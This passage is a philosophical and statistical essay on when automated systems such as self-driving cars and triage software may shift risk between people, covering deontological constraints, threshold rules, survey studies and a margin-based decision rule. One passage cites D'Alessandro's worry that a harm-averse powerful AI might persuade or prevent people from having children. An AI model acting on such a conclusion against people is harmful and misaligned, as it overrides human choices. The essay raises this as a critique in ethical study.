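The total harm from such an error can be small. In the ventilator example, SOFA's racial bias led to about one extra death for every 25 choices it reversed, so an agent that counts only totals has little reason to correct it quickly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a stricter principle, that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A cyclist whose thin ribs nobody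 could detect can still expect to benefit from a system that lowers risk overall. But older cyclists as a group could show from injury records that the system made them worse off. Under Hansson's principle, that defeats the case for moving risk onto them, even if fewer people are hurt in total.

### Imposing harm and failing to prevent it

Many people think that injuring someone is worse than failing to save someone from an equal injury. On that view, a small expected gain does not justify moving risk. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) distinguish two versions of this view, using a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to a beach to save five people from the tide, and someone who cannot move is blocking the only road that will get you there in time. Most people think you must not drive over them.

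One principle is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. That makes killing the one person worse than letting the five die, but driving on would also actively save the five. To explain why driving on is still wrong, MacAskill and Mogensen, following Shelly Kagan, add that the reasons against harming are stronger than the reasons for giving an equal benefit. For example, if harm to B counts double, a system may not spare A a 30% risk by putting a 20% risk on B, because the 20% counts as 40%.

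The extra weight is easier to defend in some cases than in others. If a hospital gives a liver to A instead of B, B's disease does the harm, not the hospital. Taking away a ventilator that B is already using is much closer to imposing harm. Cars are harder to classify, because a car that stays in its lane, brakes and hits A injures somebody, just as a car that turns and hits someone else does. A bystander on the pavement has the strongest complaint, because they were in no danger until the car turned.

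Defenders of risk-sharing software often reply that it improves everyone's prospects, since nobody yet knows who will be in which position. The German ethics commission accepted balancing risks partly for that reason. MacAskill and Mogensen test the idea with Frances Kamm's case of a town that considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. If someone is in the way while the ambulance is rushing patients to hospital, the AI will prevent it from stopping whenever running that person over would save more people on board. All residents are equally likely to need the ambulance and equally likely to be in its path, so each resident's chances of survival improve, but MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it.

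One might reply that the purchase is wrong only because the town is using the AI to do what a human driver may not. They answer that it would be just as wrong if the town wanted the ambulance for its efficiency, or if the law required every vehicle to drive itself. This answer relies on intuition, so it gives someone who would happily live in that town no reason to change their mind. The ambulance also kills deliberately and with near certainty, so people who reject it might still accept a planner that raises a cyclist's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 to spare a pedestrian a much larger risk.

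### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

Some moral theories forbid killing an innocent person whatever the benefits. They cannot forbid every act that has some chance of killing one, because that would rule out even driving a friend to the airport. The obvious solution is to set a threshold and permit an act only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below, say, 10%.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith attacked this solution in 2006 with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. The theory permits shooting a murderer but not someone who has no idea of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Each shot is below the 10% threshold, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is $1-0.92^2$, or 15.4%, so the theory permits each shot but forbids taking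 both. Judging each shot separately does not help if a single bullet could hit both skiers. The theory would then permit killing them with two bullets but not with one, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets makes a moral difference.

A software release is similar to the single bullet. Suppose a company sets a threshold of 0.1% for the chance of wrongly killing someone, and its cars will face 5,000 emergencies in which shifting risk carries exactly that chance. Each manoeuvre meets the threshold, but if the cases are independent, the decision to release the software has a 99.3% chance of wrongly killing at least one person, which is far above it.

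Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. That would permit the release if no individual faced more than a 0.1% risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. The first is that the same person may face many small risks in a row, which brings back the original problem. The second is that the rule permits spreading risk very widely but forbids concentrating it slightly above the limit. It would permit exposing 10,000 people to a 0.09% risk of death, killing about nine of them, but forbid exposing one person to a 0.11% risk.

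A weight avoids these difficulties better than a threshold. Suppose the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach also defends duty-based theories against the general charge that they cannot handle risk, arguing that the debate has confused several types of theory. Other philosophers doubt that any such calculation can capture what is wrong with endangering people. Someone whom a driver recklessly endangers but does not hit may have a real complaint, which a calculation that counts only injuries leaves out.

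### If every action harms someone

*The Paralysis Argument* starts from ordinary actions. Driving to a shop slightly delays other people, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. Those children and their descendants will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. The driver cannot foresee any of this and has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents. But if causing a death is worse than preventing one is good, the deaths caused weigh more, and the driver should have stayed at home. MacAskill and Mogensen think the best way for people who accept this asymmetry to avoid that conclusion is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future as well.

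Unruh (2023) offers a simpler solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. If an action does not increase anyone's risk in advance, causing harm through it is no worse than allowing the same harm. The trip to the shop does not change anyone's prospects, so the driver may go.

Under Unruh's answer, the asymmetry still applies to a car that steers towards a cyclist it can see, since that clearly raises the cyclist's risk. The answer's implications for the software are less clear. When released, the software may raise nobody's risk, because each person is as likely to be spared as endangered. The verdict then depends on whether we judge the release or the manoeuvre, and the ambulance case is a reason not to judge only the release. If the software underestimates the danger to a group, this choice may make no difference, because the group's risk can rise as soon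 as the software is in use.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, endorses Unruh's reply but doubts that moral rules against harm would make a powerful AI safe. A system that gives harms much more weight than benefits might conclude that people should stop having children, because every new life contains some suffering that its pleasures do not outweigh by enough. It might then try to persuade people to stop, or prevent them from having children. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, having children might be permissible, but D'Alessandro thinks that comes close to abandoning duties and simply seeking the best overall result.

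A route planner can't cause human extinction, but another of D'Alessandro's points applies to it. A threshold for what is permissible does not rank two options that both exceed it. If a car is about to hit one of two people, it may have no permissible option. Choosing the less bad collision still requires harm estimates, even if the car's designers reject the aim of minimising expected harm.

### What people want a car to do

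In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked people about nearly the same choice. In their first experiment, 872 online participants read about a self-driving car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car could brake and stay in its lane, or brake and swerve towards a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants learned that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, and others that the car could not estimate that chance.

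*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that more than 85% of participants preferred staying in the lane. Nobody chose to swerve when the risk was 20% for the pedestrian and 50% for the bystander. When both risks were 50%, participants still found staying more acceptable. The summary gives no separate figure for the hardest test of this default, in which swerving would have reduced the risk from 80% to 50%. But Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in the lane as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise expected loss.

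When the risk to the bystander was unknown, support for staying fell to about 70%. This counts against the view that people demand stronger evidence before imposing harm, since they were more willing to swerve when they had less evidence. Perhaps a known 50% risk made swerving look clearly wrong in the mildest case, while an unknown risk let people hope the risk was lower.

The second experiment, with 766 participants, tested the effect of hindsight. About 40% thought swerving was the right policy when the car had swerved without hitting anyone, but fewer than 20% did when it had hit someone. Opinions about staying in the lane did not depend on what happened. A company whose cars shift risk should therefore expect more blame for its unlucky decisions than one whose cars only brake, although a bad outcome doesn't show that a decision was wrong.

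People are more willing to move risk in ordinary traffic. Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other cars and let them slide it to any of 99 positions. A collision was least likely in the middle position. Moving closer to one of the other cars raised the chance of hitting it, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, with one to five people in the other cars.

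On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people, accepting a higher chance of a collision to make the worst one less likely. When the numbers changed from one person on each side to five on one side and one on the other, they shifted the car by about 9 of the 99 steps. The results were similar when participants imagined themselves inside the car, so they accepted some extra risk to themselves. In a follow-up test, 92% correctly said that the middle position was safest for them. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

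The sample is less representative than it sounds. In the study's preprint, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that 4,104 people started the survey, but more than half could not finish it because they did not answer both comprehension questions correctly. Respondents also faced no consequences for their answers, since the risks were imaginary. In his doctoral dissertation, also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) lists further objections from philosophers, including that popular preferences may be racist and that a survey collects people's choices without their arguments for them.

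The two sets of results are compatible. Most participants did not want a car to steer into a bystander in an emergency, but they accepted small adjustments among people already sharing the road. Neither study told participants that the estimates might be much less accurate for some kinds of people than for others, so their answers cannot show how much error the public would accept.

### A rule with a margin

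A planner can take both the uncertainty of its estimates and the extra weight of imposed harm into account by requiring a margin. Write $\hat h_A$ for the estimated harm removed from A, $\hat h_B$ for the estimated harm added to B, and $\sigma_D$ for the standard error of the difference between them. The system shifts risk only if

$$\hat h_A-\hat h_B > z\,\sigma_D + w\,\hat h_B.$$

The gain must exceed $z$ standard errors, and $w$ is the extra weight on imposed harm. Harm to the two people counts equally when $w=0$, and the harm to B counts double when $w=1$. With a flat prior and $w=0$, a $z$ of 1.64 limits the chance of a sign error to 5%, and a $z$ of 2.33 limits it to 1%.

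Suppose a car will hit a pedestrian unless it steers towards a cyclist. Steering would remove a 36% risk of serious injury from the pedestrian and put a 12% risk on the cyclist, a gain of 24 percentage points. The standard errors are 8 and 10 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.3, which makes $\sigma_D$ 10.8 points. The table shows the gain required and what the car would do under each version of the rule.

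| $z$ | Equal weight ($w=0$) | Half as much again ($w=0.5$) | Double weight ($w=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0: steer | 6.0: steer | 12.0: steer |
| 1 | 10.8: steer | 16.8: steer | 22.8: steer |
| 1.64 | 17.7: steer | 23.7: steer | 29.7: stay |
| 2.33 | 25.1: stay | 31.1: stay | 37.1: stay |

The chance that steering would do more harm than staying is only 1.3%, but the strictest version of the rule still keeps the car in its lane. Someone who counts imposed harm double would steer if they required a safety margin of one standard error or less, but would stay if they required 1.64.

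The rule depends on an accurate standard error. In the ovarian cancer study, the standard error was about 1 point from sampling alone and about 10 points with the other sources of variation included. If the engineers used 1 point for both the pedestrian and the cyclist, the car would steer under every version in the table. A standard error also doesn't cover a consistent bias, such as SOFA's underestimate of deaths among people over 80. Engineers have to correct the estimates for a known bias, because a wider margin would only make the system act less often.

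A margin also protects whoever the default favours, even if the other person is more vulnerable. Suppose the cyclist is a child, and the lack of data on children raises the standard error for the cyclist to 30 points. Then $\sigma_D$ is 28.6 and the car stays in its lane even with $z=1$, which seems right. But if the child is the pedestrian and the cyclist is an adult whose risk is known to within 8 points, $\sigma_D$ is again 28.6, and the car stays in its lane and hits the child because data on children are scarce. German and European rules against using personal characteristics might also forbid a margin that depends on age.

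### What a margin costs

A large margin can lead to deaths because it blocks many shifts that would have helped. The next table shows the results of 1,000 choices with no extra weight on imposed harm. As before, the standard error of the difference is 14.1 points, and the true differences have a standard deviation of 10 points. Neither option is better on average in the first three columns of results, but in the last column the default is better by an average of 10 points.

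| $z$ | Shifts made | Shifts that raise the risk | Injuries prevented | Injuries prevented if the default is usually better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 152 | 23.0 | −8.7 |
| 1 | 207 | 37 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.64 | 90 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| 2.33 | 29 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

If neither option is usually better, any margin increases total harm. Raising $z$ from 0 to 1.64 avoids about 142 mistaken shifts, but about 14 more people are injured. This is because most of the mistakes are small, since a system tends to misjudge which risk is larger when the two are nearly equal, while many of the blocked shifts would have had large benefits. Anyone who accepts the additional injuries has to give a moral reason, such as the difference between imposing harm and failing to prevent it.

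If the default is usually better, some margin reduces harm even for an agent who cares only about totals. With no margin, shifting causes 8.7 more injuries than never shifting at all. The best multiple is

$$z=\frac{\mu\,\sigma_D}{\tau^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the default's average advantage and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true differences. Here it is 10 × 14.1 / 100, or about 1.4. A noisier estimate calls for a larger multiple as well as a larger standard error, so the required gain rises with the square of the error.

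The right margin therefore depends on the default. Braking in lane probably has a large advantage over swerving, for the reasons Davnall gives, so a car needs a substantial margin before it swerves. A queue for ventilators has no such advantage if order of arrival is unrelated to who will survive, and a margin in its favour would mostly lead to more deaths. For smaller choices, such as how much room a car leaves when overtaking, there may be no obvious default to favour.
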